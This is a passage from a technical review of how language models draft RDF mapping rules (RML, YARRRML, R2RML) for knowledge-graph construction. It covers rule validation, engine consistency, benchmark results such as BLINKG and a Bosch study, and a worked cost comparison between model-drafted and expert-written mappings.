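Suppose the model writes a mapping instead, and the table has another column with the next station on the line. If the mapping uses that column for the parent, all million links are wrong, a hundred times as many. The validators may all still accept the graph, since every value is a real station. But a person can see the error in any row they check, and can correct every link by changing one column name and running the engine again.

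If a mapping mixed up minutes and seconds, as in the film example from Hofer and colleagues, every film's recorded length would be 60 times too short. That error would be easy to notice in a sample and easy to correct.

This advantage depends on someone looking at a sample. If nobody does, the mapping is worse, because it produces a million wrong links instead of 10,000. It also depends on the rule being wrong in most rows, because a sample can miss a rarer error. In an example from Das and colleagues, a query translates three job codes into IRIs, such as CLERK into "general-office". If one employee in 1,000 has a fourth job that the query doesn't cover, that employee gets no role, and a check of 100 random rows misses the problem about 90% of the time. Listing the distinct values in the job column would reveal the fourth job immediately.

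A mapping also makes corrections last. If the timetable changes every month, the engine can apply the corrected rules to each new version. A model that writes the triples from scratch may make new mistakes in different rows, and any corrections people made to last month's graph are lost.

### Checking the rules before there are any data

A converter turns the YARRRML line for names into RML, roughly as follows:

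```
rml:predicateObjectMap [
    rml:predicate ex:name ;
    rml:objectMap [ rml:reference "name" ]
] .
```

A mapping written in R2RML or RML is itself RDF, so the programs that check data can also check the mapping's rules. Dimou (2020), in *R2RML and RML Comparison for RDF Generation, their Rules Validation*, illustrates the benefit with a table of four pole vaulters. A faulty mapping gives the athletes the class `foaf:Document` and declares their family names to be integers. Each of the four family-name triples then breaks two rules of the vocabulary, so a validator reports eight violations. With four million such triples, it would report eight million. Checking the mapping produces two violations in either case, and both point to the lines that need correcting. Two violations also fit easily into a prompt that asks a language model to repair the mapping.

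The method goes back to 2015, when Dimou, Kontokostas and colleagues adapted a tool for testing RDF data (*Assessing and Refining Mappings to RDF to Improve Dataset Quality*). The tool turns an ontology's axioms into queries that look for violations, and they rewrote these queries to read the mapping rules instead of the triples. They also generated 78 tests for the mapping language itself, which a mapping can fail even if it is valid RDF. One of them checks that each triples map has exactly one rule for its subject.

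One of their tests can find fault 6 in the rules, but only if the mapping links its blocks explicitly. In the mapping above, the engine builds the parent's IRI from text, and nothing in that line shows which class the parent has. The line could instead refer to the `stations` block:

```
- p: ex:parentStation
  o:
    mapping: stations
    condition:
      function: equal
      parameters:
        - [str1, $(parent station), s]
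        - [str2, $(id), o]
```

For each stop, this join finds the station whose id equals the stop's parent station and uses that station's IRI as the object. The test can now confirm that the parents come from a block with the class `ex:Station`, which matches the range of `ex:parentStation`. If the model had written `mapping: stops`, the test would report an error before the engine produced any triples.

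A drawback of the join is that it drops a link without an error when the parent record is missing. In the YARRRML *Tutorial*, a TV character first appears in episode 21, but the file of episodes doesn't include that episode, so the engine produces no link. In the same way, a stop whose parent is the undefined station st10 would lose its parent. Without the join, the mapping would write the link, and SHACL would then report that st10 isn't a station. A pipeline that uses the join should therefore compare the number of links with the number of filled cells in the parent column.

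Automatic corrections to the rules need care too. When a linked block has the wrong class, one refinement that Dimou and colleagues propose is to add the class the property expects. If the parent link pointed to the `stops` block, this would make every stop a station as well. Their tests also cover disjointness, so they could catch this error, but only if the ontology declares the two classes disjoint.

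Some errors depend on the data values, so checking the rules alone can't find them. Dimou counts violations of limits on the number of values among these errors, which covers faults 4 and 5 when the source causes them. Dimou and colleagues add the example of a column that should hold web identifiers but contains the word "American". Their workflow therefore checks the rules first, then runs them on all or part of the data and checks the output.

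### Do engines agree on what a rule means?

Checking the rules is useful only if the engine interprets them as the checker does. Min Oo and Hartig (2025), in *An Algebraic Foundation for Knowledge Graph Construction*, note that RML's definition was informal and that different engines failed various conformance tests. They define its meaning with an algebra, a small set of exact operations on tables. A program can translate an RML mapping into these operations, much as databases do with queries, and developers can then prove that a faster order of operations gives the same triples.

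The algebra includes only valid triples in the output. In one example, a row has the plain text "knows" where a property should be, so it produces no triple. R2RML is stricter about bad data. If a mapping declares a column of ages to be integers and one cell contains "unknown", an engine that needs that value must stop the operation and report an error. A missing triple is easier to overlook than an error, so a pipeline should also count the rows that produce no triples.

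Engines have become more consistent, but they still differ. In a 2026 challenge that Chaves-Fraga and colleagues describe, three of the five participating engines fully or almost fully complied with five parts of the new RML specification.

Engines can also be slow, especially on joins. In *SDM-RDFizer*, Iglesias, Jozashoori and colleagues (2020) ran two widely used engines on a join over about 1 GB of biomedical data. One ran out of memory, and the other had not finished after 48 hours. Their own engine first builds an index of the values to match. For the stops, the index would list each station's id with its IRI, so the engine could look up each stop's parent station directly. With a million stops and 1,000 stations, that takes a million lookups instead of up to a billion comparisons.

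### Proving that a mapping is correct

The tests check the rules for known kinds of error. *Towards Verifiable Declarative Mappings* (Kamburjan and Pereira, 2026) proposes proving that a mapping satisfies a SHACL shape for every possible input file. With such a proof, a project could skip SHACL validation of the finished graph.

Their method translates the mapping into an OCaml function and the shape into a logical statement about the function's output. The verification tool Cameleer then tries to prove the statement automatically. Their example is a table of users with an id, a name and a role, and the shape requires each user to have exactly one role. They print a proof of a simpler property and put the full specification in supplementary material. A person currently writes the logical statement by hand.

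The example also shows how easily such a proof can miss an assumption. Kamburjan and Pereira state that the file must have no missing values, and they consider it easy to see that the mapping then satisfies the shape. But it doesn't if the file contains these two rows:

| id | first | last | role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | Schmitt | Admin |
| 1 | Peter | Schmitt | Editor |

The mapping builds the user's IRI from the id, so both rows describe the same user, who now has two roles. The claim is true only if ids are unique, which a program has to check in the data. Fault 5 is the same error with stops instead of users.

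The translation can also go wrong. In the paper, the mapping and the shape use the class `dp:User`, but the OCaml function uses `dp:person`. The function also uses `dp:hasName` where the mapping has `dp:name` for users and `dp:roleName` for roles. A proof about this function would not apply to the mapping. Kamburjan and Pereira drafted the OCaml with the coding tool Claude Code and then edited it. They plan to define the translation systematically for all of RML, which should prevent such mismatches, but for now the method is a proposal with one worked example.

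### When there is no column to map

A mapping needs a source with a regular structure. The facts in a safety report or a news article aren't in columns, so no mapping rule can refer to them. The model can still write an intermediate representation, but it has to be a table of values the model found in the text.

In 2024, Maushagen, Sepehri and colleagues, in *Populating CSV Files from Unstructured Text with LLMs for KG Generation*, described a prototype that uses GPT-4 to fill in spreadsheets with details of animal tests from official opinions on the safety of cosmetic ingredients. Toxicologists were already reading these documents and entering the details themselves, and an existing RML mapping turned the spreadsheets into a graph. The researchers chose a table partly because domain experts can check a spreadsheet more easily than RDF, and partly because earlier studies had found problems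 with the RDF and mappings that models wrote.

GPT-4 struggled to produce a coherent table with many columns, so the prototype sends a separate prompt for each column. The prompt contains the column's name, its category, the text and an instruction to answer "-" if the model can't find the value. Some ambiguous column names misled the model, and adding the category partly solved this. The toxicologist can ask the model to fill in a single cell again, or press a button to ask it which passage a value came from.

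Maushagen and colleagues did not measure accuracy or run a user study, but one of them, a toxicologist, found that the results were often coherent. The model they used is now old, and current models would probably handle wide tables better. A better model would not necessarily fix two weaknesses in the design. Each prompt starts a new session, so if a document describes several tests, the dose and the outcome could come from different tests. The mapping also has to treat "-" as a missing value, or the engine will copy it into the graph as data.

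SPIRES, an extraction method from biomedicine, uses a schema in place of the spreadsheet. The user lists the fields and describes each one in a few words. The method then works in four steps:

1. A program turns the schema into a template, and the model fills it in from the text.
2. If a field has parts of its own, such as a dose with an amount and a unit, the program sends that piece of text back to the model with a template for the parts.
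3. The program looks up the names in existing vocabularies and replaces them with identifiers.
4. The program writes the result in the required format.

The lookup solves much of the problem with opaque codes, because the model only has to write a name such as "apoptosis". An identifier from a lookup always exists, but it may belong to the wrong thing, since "Berlin" could mean Berlin, Germany or Berlin, New Hampshire. If the lookup finds nothing, the program can keep the plain name for a person to resolve.

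With either method, ordinary code still handles the syntax, and the schema or mapping fixes the properties and classes. A table with one parent column also prevents a row from having two parents. But the model chooses the value in every cell, so the chances for error grow with the number of documents, and the errors are scattered again. At a 1% error rate, a million cells contain 10,000 wrong values, and correcting the mapping doesn't fix any of them.

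Asking the model for supporting quotations, as some of the systems described earlier do, can recover part of the lost guarantee. The model may invent or alter a quotation, but a program can check whether those exact words occur in the document and contain the value. This check catches a station that the text never mentions, but not one taken from a sentence about another stop.

Many sources are partly structured. A table of medicines may have separate columns for the name and the manufacturer but describe the dosage in a sentence. The mapping can copy the name and manufacturer columns, and the model only needs to read the dosage column, so its scattered errors are limited to the dosage data in the graph.

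## How good are the mappings that models write?

An engine applies each rule of a mapping to every row, so the quality of the graph depends on a few dozen choices that the model makes once. In published tests, models usually choose the right classes and properties when the column names resemble the ontology's terms. They are much worse at writing rules that link one record to another, and most of their rules are wrong when the source and the ontology organise the same facts differently. These tests used models from 2023 to 2025, so current ones probably do better.

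### Early mappings often didn't run

The film experiment with two properties for running time was also the first study of whether language models can write RML. In 2024, Hofer and colleagues gave five commercial models a small part of DBpedia's ontology and a JSON record for the film *Diamonds* that lists ten of the people involved. Each model wrote 40 mappings without seeing an example of RML. If a file did not parse, the model was given the parser's error message and had up to two chances to fix it.

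Twenty-six of Claude 3 Opus's 40 mappings produced at least one triple, compared with 13 of GPT-4 Turbo's. Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro wrote no usable mappings. Invalid syntax caused only some of the failures. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually wrote valid Turtle, but more than 90% of its mappings made the engine stop with an error. Other mappings ran without an error but produced no triples, usually because the expression that selects data from the JSON file didn't match anything.

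The mappings that worked usually copied plain values correctly. For each property with a plain value, such as the title or a birth year, at least 18 of Claude's 26 mappings produced the right value with the right data type. Claude also used the correct running-time property, the one in minutes, in 24 mappings, while GPT-4 Turbo used the one in seconds in 10 of its 13.

Neither model correctly linked the film to any person by job. The JSON record lists everyone together and gives each person a category, such as "actor" or "director", while the ontology has a separate property for each job. A correct mapping has to select the people whose category is "actor" and link the film to them with `dbo:starring`, then do the same for directors, writers and so on. The YARRRML mapping for the stop table needs a similar condition to separate stops from stations. Seven of Claude's mappings used `dbo:starring`,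 but none linked the film to the right people.

In *Utilizing large language models for semantic enrichment of infrastructure condition data* (2025), Höltgen, Zentgraf and colleagues tested two GPT and two Llama models on relational databases from the construction industry. According to a summary by Castedo and colleagues, the models wrote a database query, matched the result to an ontology and wrote an R2RML mapping. The models invented ontology terms and had trouble with R2RML's syntax. GPT-4o did best, especially with worked examples in the prompt, and it could infer relationships that the database recorded only as pairs of ids in a separate table.

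### Valid files with wrong rules

At the engineering company Bosch, data about a single machine may be spread over several databases, which makes it difficult to count the winding machines in a plant. In *LLM-Supported Manufacturing Mapping Generation* (December 2025), Schmidt, Grangel-González and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write mappings for three of these sources, which cover project management, hardware and software, and finance. Each source is a table with 16 or 17 columns and has its own ontology with three to five classes. Domain and knowledge experts had already written the correct mappings by hand.

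The researchers varied three parts of the prompt:

- The data sample contained only the column headers, the headers and 20 rows, or the headers and 200 rows.
- The help with the format was nothing, a general template, or a worked example for the same source.
- A program trimmed the ontology in one of three ways. It removed everything except the classes, properties and their basic descriptions, or kept the terms most similar to the column names, or asked the language model to choose.

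This gives 27 combinations, or 81 runs over the three tables. GPT-4 Turbo wrote valid YARRRML in 78 of them. The other three files contained a duplicate key, which YARRRML's underlying notation doesn't allow. In a second test with RML, the researchers left out the settings that had done badly, and all 36 files were valid.

Valid syntax did not guarantee that a mapping would produce a graph. Schmidt and colleagues list the graphs from the 19 best YARRRML combinations. There would be 57 if every mapping had worked, but nine are missing. Two of the missing graphs come from files with a duplicate key. The other seven mappings passed the syntax check and still produced no graph, for example because they referred to ids that the engine couldn't find.

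The mappings that ran also contained wrong rules. The score compares their rules with the experts' and ignores differences in how the subject's IRI is built. The best combination, with 20 rows, a template and the simplest trimming, had a mean F1 of 0.77 for YARRRML, while the best for RML was 0.70. On the project management table, the precision of 0.79 and recall of 0.73 correspond to a mapping with 14 rules, of which 11 match the experts' 15. An engineer would have had to correct or delete three rules and add up to four. The table has 2,215 rows, and each wrong rule could affect all of them.

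Averaging the published F1 scores for each setting gives this table:

| Setting | YARRRML | RML |
|---|---|---|
| Headers only | 0.62 | Not tested |
| Headers and 20 rows | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Headers and 200 rows | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| No help with the format | 0.63 | Not tested |
| Template | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Worked example | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Trimmed to basic descriptions | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Trimmed by similarity | 0.67 | 0.63 |
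| Trimmed by the language model | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. Each combination ran only once per table, and the answer keys are so short that a single rule can change a score by several points. Comparing the first two trimming methods gives a rough idea of the noise. In the RML test, they kept the relevant classes and properties equally well, yet similarity did better for YARRRML and worse for RML.

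In both languages, a sample of 20 rows worked better than one of 200, and trimming by the language model worked worst. It is fairly clear that trimming did worst because the model often removed terms that the mapping needed. The model's choice of properties that link one thing to another had an F1 of 0.43, against 1.0 for the other two methods.

Runs with 200 rows may have done badly partly because the rows interacted with the worked examples. Nine YARRRML runs combined the two. In five of them, every rule the model wrote was correct, but it wrote only three or four of about 15. Experts had written the examples for the same sources, so the model may have copied the example and stopped.

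The scores also depend on lenient treatment of IRIs, and they fell sharply when Schmidt and colleagues required the IRIs to match as well. In the film experiment, the same requirement reduced the median F1 to zero for both models. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an expert can easily fix a wrong IRI pattern. But the Bosch graph was meant to connect the three databases. If one mapping writes `ex:machine/123` and another writes `ex:asset/123` for the same machine, a query for the cost of the machines in a plant finds no costs, although both mappings may have perfect scores under the lenient scoring.

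### A benchmark without the syntax

BLINKG, the benchmark that includes the Madrid metro data, scores each kind of choice separately, whereas an overall F1 doesn't show which rules a model gets wrong. Castedo and colleagues also remove syntax from the test by asking for a table instead of a mapping file. Each row describes one rule, and the columns give the source field, the property, the class of the subject, the class of the thing it links to, the pattern for the subject's IRI, the join condition, the data type, the language and any function that converts the value. The table is an intermediate representation, since ordinary code could turn a correct one into RML.

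The benchmark has three scenarios of increasing difficulty:

- The basic scenario has eight small cases about people, sports and cities. In one case, a file of students and a file of sports are connected only by a third file with pairs of ids.
- The metro scenario uses the Madrid timetable files and an ontology modelled closely on their format. Names mostly match, but the files also contain codes. For example, a number shows whether a row in the stops file is a stop, a station or an entrance, and the mapping has to choose the class accordingly.
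- The procurement scenario uses an XML record from Spain's public procurement platform and part of the European Union's eProcurement Ontology. Both describe public contracts, but different organisations developed them independently.

A buyer in the procurement scenario shows why the last one is hard. The Spanish record describes a buyer in one block, with a name, an identifier and an address, but the ontology treats the role of buyer, the organisation that plays it, the identifier and the address as separate things. The mapping therefore has to create several IRIs from one block and link them. Of the 26 rules in the answer key, 16 need a join, compared with 9 of 72 in the metro scenario.

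The six models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o3, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Each received the data, the ontology and instructions, but no examples, and answered three times. Several specialists in building knowledge graphs judged the answers against the key. The table shows the lowest and highest F1 among the six models, based on the specialists' judgments.

| Choice | Basic | Metro | Procurement |
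|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.88–0.97 | 0.75–0.99 | 0.05–0.54 |
| Property | 0.84–0.97 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.15–0.53 |
| Class of the linked thing | 0.79–1.00 | 0.13–0.99 | 0.08–0.63 |
| Source field | 0.80–0.89 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.00–0.09 |
| IRI pattern | 0.50–0.97 | 0.39–0.99 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Join condition | 0.21–0.92 | 0.05–0.66 | 0.00–0.05 |
| Data type | 0.71–0.96 | 0.71–0.90 | 0.09–0.52 |
| Language | 0.70–1.00 | Not tested | Not tested |
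| Function name | Not tested | 0.64–0.89 | 0.00–0.84 |
| Function output | Not tested | 0.26–0.86 | 0.00 |

(The data type range for procurement leaves out GPT-4o. Its published precision, recall and F1 are identical to its metro figures, which is probably a copying mistake.)

In the metro scenario, which is the closest to the stop table, all six models chose the right property almost every time. This suggests that a model would rarely write `ex:hasParentStation` in a mapping for that table if the prompt contained the ontology. Joins were much harder. Gemini scored best, at 0.66, and the two weakest models got almost none right. Similar names help a model find a property, but they don't show which rows a join should connect.

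Conversions gave mixed results. In the metro scenario, Gemini named suitable functions with an F1 of 0.86 but described their output correctly with an F1 of only 0.29. DeepSeek scored 0.89 for naming functions and 0.86 for describing their output. Castedo and colleagues also found that models were unexpectedly good at matching a value to the right concept in a fixed list, such as a code for wheelchair access, but they don't publish a separate score for this.

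In the procurement scenario, the best models scored 0.84 for function names, 0.63 for the class of the linked thing and about 0.5 for classes, properties and data types. IRI patterns, join conditions and function outputs were almost all wrong, and the experts accepted almost none of the source fields. A rule that reads from the wrong field is useless even if its property is right. The low scores for IRI patterns and joins suggest that the models failed to split a block of XML into separate things and connect them.

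### The automatic score and the experts

Having experts mark every answer is slow, so BLINKG also has an automatic score. A program pairs each row of the model's table with a row of the answer key, mainly by the property, and then compares the cells. It calculates three similarity scores, each at most 1:

- $s_{\text{lev}}$ measures how few characters have to change to turn one text into the other.
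- $s_{\text{raw}}$ measures how close the two texts are in meaning, according to a language model.
- $s_{\text{verbal}}$ does the same after replacing each ontology term with its label or description.

The cell counts as correct if the highest of the three reaches a threshold:

$$\max(s_{\text{lev}},\, s_{\text{raw}},\, s_{\text{verbal}}) \ge 0.8$$

Castedo and colleagues chose 0.8 because, of the values they tried, it gave results closest to the experts' marks. The threshold allows for harmless differences in wording, but it can also accept a fabricated term. The real metro ontology has a property `gtfs:parentStation`. The invented `gtfs:hasParentStation` differs from it by four edits in a text of 21 characters, which gives a similarity of

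$$1 - \frac{4}{21} \approx 0.81$$

If the program compares the terms with their prefixes, this invented property counts as correct. A term check would reject it.

In the procurement scenario, F1 scores from the automatic evaluation and from the experts' judgments differed by an average of 0.32 to 0.42, depending on the model, compared with 0.11 to 0.24 in the other two scenarios. The table shows how the two methods scored DeepSeek and Gemini in the procurement scenario, after a program had removed stray text from the answers.

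| Choice | DeepSeek, experts | DeepSeek, automatic | Gemini, experts | Gemini, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source field | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Property | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Class | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Class of the linked thing | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Function name | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The two methods roughly agree on classes and disagree completely on source fields and function names. Castedo and colleagues don't explain the difference in detail, but the nature of the answers suggests some reasons. A source field in XML is a long path, and paths to different values can be almost the same. In the published excerpt, the paths to the buyer's city and postcode share everything but the last word:

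```
entry/cac-place-ext:ContractFolderStatus/cac:Party/cac:PostalAddress/cbc:CityName
entry/cac-place-ext:ContractFolderStatus/cac:Party/cac:PostalAddress/cbc:PostalZone
```

Their character similarity is about 0.90, so a rule that copied the postcode into the city field would pass, although the experts would reject it. With function names, a correct answer can fail because the model may describe the right conversion in words that have little in common with the name in the key.

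The automatic score is probably also too lenient on wrong answers. For five of the six models, it gave the source fields in the procurement scenario a precision of 1.00, which would mean that everything the models wrote was correct. The experts gave the same answers a precision of 0.08 or less.

These problems affect how to read some of the benchmark's main findings. Castedo and colleagues report that no kind of choice had a mean similarity above 0.53 in the procurement scenario, and that most models scored below 0.20 for function names in the metro scenario. The first finding broadly agrees with the experts' low marks, but the second doesn't, because the experts gave the metro function names between 0.64 and 0.89. The evidence that models are weak at joins is much stronger, because the experts also gave joins low marks.

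### Do examples in the prompt help?

For the procurement scenario, Castedo and colleagues also tested prompts with one example and with several. They used only DeepSeek, which they considered the best model in most scenarios. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Examples | Source field | Property | Class | Class of the linked thing | IRI pattern | Data type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
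| One | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Several | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

Examples greatly improved the IRI patterns and the source fields. Both follow conventions that a model can copy, such as how to combine a base address with an id or how to write a path. The choice of classes became somewhat worse. The answer key has only three data types, which is too few to interpret the results for them.

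DeepSeek scored zero on joins and functions with every prompt. The zero for joins is convincing because the experts also gave its joins zero in the main test. The zero for functions is doubtful because the scores in this comparison resemble the automatic ones, and the automatic method had already given DeepSeek's function names zero where the experts gave 0.84. The large gain on source fields is also doubtful because the automatic method can accept an almost correct path.

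Worked examples seemed to help much more in the crop study, probably because they showed how to arrange the triples. A few example procurement rules may not show how the remaining parts of a deeply nested record connect. Testing this would require an example of every join pattern.

### How far the results apply to current systems

Castedo and colleagues divided BLINKG's metro and procurement scenarios into smaller problems to fit the models' input limits, which probably makes the task easier than in a real project. Each problem has a group of related classes and their files, so each prompt contains fewer terms to confuse. The metro data and both real ontologies are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Castedo and colleagues propose using artificial ontologies and data in future versions to measure how much of the performance comes from memory.

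In other respects, the tests underestimate how well models would do in a good pipeline. The models wrote each mapping without running it or seeing its output. In the film experiment they got error messages from the parser, but no warning when a mapping produced no triples. A program could easily report that, as well as how many stops have no parent or how many rows produced no output.

The models are also old. The Bosch study used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, and the newest models in BLINKG are from 2025. The choice of model makes a large difference on the tasks that look hardest. On the joins in the basic scenario, Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.32 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92. Results for models from late 2026 could be much better, so the low scores for procurement do not establish a limit on what language models can do. Commercial models also change or disappear during testing.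 Providers withdrew or restricted o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro during the BLINKG experiments, and Castedo and colleagues had to repeat the whole evaluation with newer models.

The 2026 Knowledge Graph Construction Challenge, which Chaves-Fraga and colleagues describe, had a track for new ways to define, generate and run mappings. One of its two tasks was close to BLINKG's procurement scenario, with European procurement notices in XML and a subset of the same ontology. Nobody submitted a finished entry, though the team behind one engine, Typhon-RML, reported an exploratory attempt in which an AI agent wrote the mapping rules. The lack of finished entries is weak evidence about whether current models can do the task, because only a handful of teams took part in the whole challenge. The organisers concluded that a future edition needs clearer criteria, including whether the mapping works, whether people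 can read it, whether it carries over to other data, and what it costs.

Castedo and colleagues conclude that highly complex cases require combining language models with symbolic methods such as OWL inference or constraint validation. Their experiments don't test this, since all six models worked without a reasoner or a validator. Their results suggest which errors such a combination could catch. An invented property would fail a term check, and a link to the wrong class could contradict a range axiom. But if a rule reads the buyer's city from the postcode field, the value is still text attached to a valid property, so a validator would accept it unless someone had written a constraint on what a city name may look like.

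## When is a hybrid better than full automation or an expert's mapping?

A draft mapping with a few wrong rules is still useful if an expert can correct it faster than they could write a new one, so the choice of method depends on labour as well as accuracy. The table compares four ways of turning tabular data into a graph, with approximate times.

| | Model writes the triples | Model drafts a mapping, programs check it | Tool derives a skeleton, a person or model fills it in | Expert writes the mapping |
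|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert work | Little, unless someone checks the triples | Ontology, shapes, tests, review | Ontology, blanks, review | Ontology, every rule |
| Time to a first graph | Minutes | Minutes for the draft, hours for the review | Days | Days to months |
| Typical error | Scattered wrong values | A valid rule with the wrong column or join | A missing rule that the ontology gave no hint of | A misunderstood column |
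| Audit | Compare triples with the source | Read the rules | Read the rules | Read the rules or ask their author |
| When the source changes | Generate and check again | Redraft and review some rules | Edit some rules | Edit some rules |

### Six person-months

Castedo and colleagues rely on a single project for their claim that mapping in large projects frequently takes more than six person-months. *Systematic Construction of Knowledge Graphs for Research-Performing Organizations* (Chaves-Fraga, Corcho and colleagues, 2022) describes that project, which built a graph from the database of Universitas XXI, a company whose software supports more than 100 universities and research centres. The whole process took six person-months, including the experts' review and generating the RDF. One project's total is weak evidence of how long mapping alone usually takes.

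A large amount of work can also be reasonable if many organisations share the result. If 100 of them could use the same mapping unchanged, six person-months of work would come to little more than one working day each.

### A skeleton from the ontology

The team had a tool called OWL2YARRRML, which reads an ontology and writes a YARRRML mapping with blanks for the column names, so the six person-months did not include writing every rule by hand.

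| The ontology contains | The tool writes | Someone has to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| A class | A block with the class and an IRI pattern | The source table and the column that identifies each thing |
| A property for plain values, with a domain | A line in that class's block, with the data type if the range gives one | The column |
| A property that links things, with a domain and a range | A link to the block for the range class | The two columns that the join compares |

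For the stop ontology, these rules give roughly this skeleton, in which `$()` marks a blank:

```
mappings:
  stop:
    sources:
      - table:
    s: ex:stop/$()
    po:
      - [a, ex:Stop]
      - p: ex:parentStation
        o:
          mapping: station
          condition:
            function: equal
            parameters:
              - [str1, $()]
              - [str2, $()]
  station:
    sources:
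      - table:
    s: ex:station/$()
    po:
      - [a, ex:Station]
```

Every class and property comes from the ontology, so the skeleton can't contain `ex:hasParentStation` or `ex:TransitStop`. The parent link also points to the right kind of thing, because the tool takes the class from the range axiom.

Two things are missing, though, with no blank to mark them. The stop ontology gives `ex:name` no domain, so the tool can't link names to stops and leaves out the line for them. Adding `rdfs:domain ex:Stop` would fix this. The condition that uses the "kind" column to separate stops from stations is also missing. The ontology can't supply that condition because it doesn't describe the source. Without it, each of the four rows produces both a stop and a station. A reasoner would not report an error, because `ex:stop/s1` and `ex:station/s1` are different IRIs, but a count would show four stops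 instead of two.

The skeleton also has no rules for converting values, such as turning a code into a term from a fixed list. In the university project, the engineers used SQL views (saved queries that behave like tables) for these conversions and for classes whose data was spread over several tables. They chose views partly because the company's database staff could maintain them without learning RDF.

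The university skeleton had more than 20,000 lines and more than 300 blocks. The team split it into 21 files, corrected each one by hand, and then searched the database for the columns to fill the blanks. A skeleton of that size saves a lot of typing, but finding the right columns is probably harder.

Castedo and colleagues suggest that the tool, OWL2RML, could be a middle ground between full automation and mappings by experts. They didn't test this, and judging by their results, the gain may be modest when a model fills in the blanks. On the metro data, models already chose properties almost perfectly but did much worse on joins, which the skeleton leaves blank. The tool may help more with a large ontology whose terms models tend to get wrong.

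A database schema can supply some of what an ontology lacks, since its keys show which column identifies a row and which columns connect two tables. Older tools such as BootOX and AutoMap4OBDA combine a database with an ontology to write R2RML mappings. Castedo and colleagues note that these tools rely heavily on heuristics and work only with relational databases. A CSV file like the stop table declares no keys.

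### Do drafts from a model save time?

At Bosch, Schmidt and colleagues asked two domain experts, who know the data, and two knowledge experts, who know the ontology, to rate the generated YARRRML mappings and graphs. On average, the experts agreed or strongly agreed that these supported their work. They were less sure about recommending the approach to colleagues, mainly because it had no user-friendly interface. They named time savings as a strength, but the study reports no timings or detailed cost analysis. The ratings show that the four experts found the drafts useful, but they are opinions of a tool from the experts' own company and don't measure how much the drafts helped.

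Ashiddiiqi, Ekaputra and colleagues (2026) did not measure time either in *Reducing Human Effort in Ontology-Based Data Integration*. They built LAMP, a pipeline that splits the mapping job into small decisions. A search first finds the ontology classes most similar to a table, and the model picks one or more of them, or none. The model then matches the table's columns to the properties of the chosen classes. A person can correct the result after the model expands abbreviated column names, after it chooses classes and after it chooses properties.

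They tested LAMP on BLINKG without any human corrections, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The published scores imply these counts for properties:

| Scenario | In the answer key | Correct suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Left for the reviewer to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro | 69 | 68 | 0 | 1 |
| Procurement | 10 | 7 | 12 | 3 |

For the metro data, the reviewer would have to confirm 68 correct matches and notice one that is missing. For procurement, most of the suggestions are wrong. However, Buss, Safari and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models*, argue that rejecting a wrong candidate often takes less effort than finding the right one, so a drafting tool should suggest too much rather than too little. By that reasoning, finding the three missing properties would take the reviewer more effort than rejecting any three of the wrong ones.

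When Ashiddiqii and colleagues put the whole task in one prompt instead of splitting it, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.33 for procurement classes and from 0.48 to 0.13 for properties. They also report that LAMP outscored BLINKG's single prompt on procurement with five of six models, for example by 0.71 to 0.35 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that gain came from human work, because they had added missing domains and ranges to the procurement ontology and turned the nested XML into nine flat tables before the test. The most impressive figure, 0.9652 for o3, matches o3's metro score to four decimal places and is probably a copying mistake. The scores also leave out joins and IRI patterns.

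### What a hybrid still asks of experts

In these projects, experts did the following work, most of which a hybrid would still need:

- **Ontology.** Someone has to choose it and repair it. The documentation for the university ontology was at first a PDF with tables and diagrams, and the engineers had to work out what the colours meant.
- **Competency questions.** At Bosch, domain experts collected them, and another expert checked that they were still current.
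- **Shapes and tests.** A model can draft shapes, but an expert has to supply the cases that should pass and fail.
- **Examples.** Bosch's experts wrote worked examples for each source, though a general template did about as well.
- **Review.** In the university project, domain experts checked that each column meant the same as its property, checked the SQL views, and pointed out columns that the engineers had missed.

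Programs can help least in judging whether a column means the same as the property it is mapped to. Chaves-Fraga, Corcho and colleagues recommend reviewers who know the subject and can query the database, because the documentation is often insufficient. Such people are scarce, and every method of producing a mapping takes some of their time.

### A break-even example

Suppose a project already has an ontology and needs to convert several tables of 10,000 rows each. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a study.

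- An expert needs 12 hours to write a mapping by hand.
- With a skeleton, the project spends 4 hours once on the tool and 8 hours per table on filling in and testing.
- With a hybrid, it spends 40 hours once on shapes, tests and prompts, and 4 hours per table on reviewing and correcting the model's draft.
- If the model writes the triples, a person checks every row, at 20 seconds each.

The table shows the total hours of human work. The model's fees are small enough to ignore.

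| Number of tables | Expert writes | Skeleton | Hybrid | Triples, all rows checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 44 | 56 |
| 5 | 60 | 44 | 60 | 278 |
| 9 | 108 | 76 | 76 | 500 |
| 20 | 240 | 164 | 120 | 1,111 |

The hybrid overtakes the expert's mappings after five tables and the skeleton after nine. The second figure depends heavily on the review time. If reviewing a draft takes $r$ hours per table, the hybrid beats the skeleton once the number of tables exceeds

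$$n = \frac{40 - 4}{8 - r}$$

With $r = 4$, this is 9 tables, and with $r = 7$ it is 36. If review takes 8 hours or more, the hybrid never catches up. A better model lowers the total only if its drafts take less time to review.

Checking every triple makes sense for small tables. At 180 rows an hour, checking a 300-row table takes less than two hours, which is quicker than any mapping in this example. Checking takes as long as an expert's mapping when the table has 2,160 rows.

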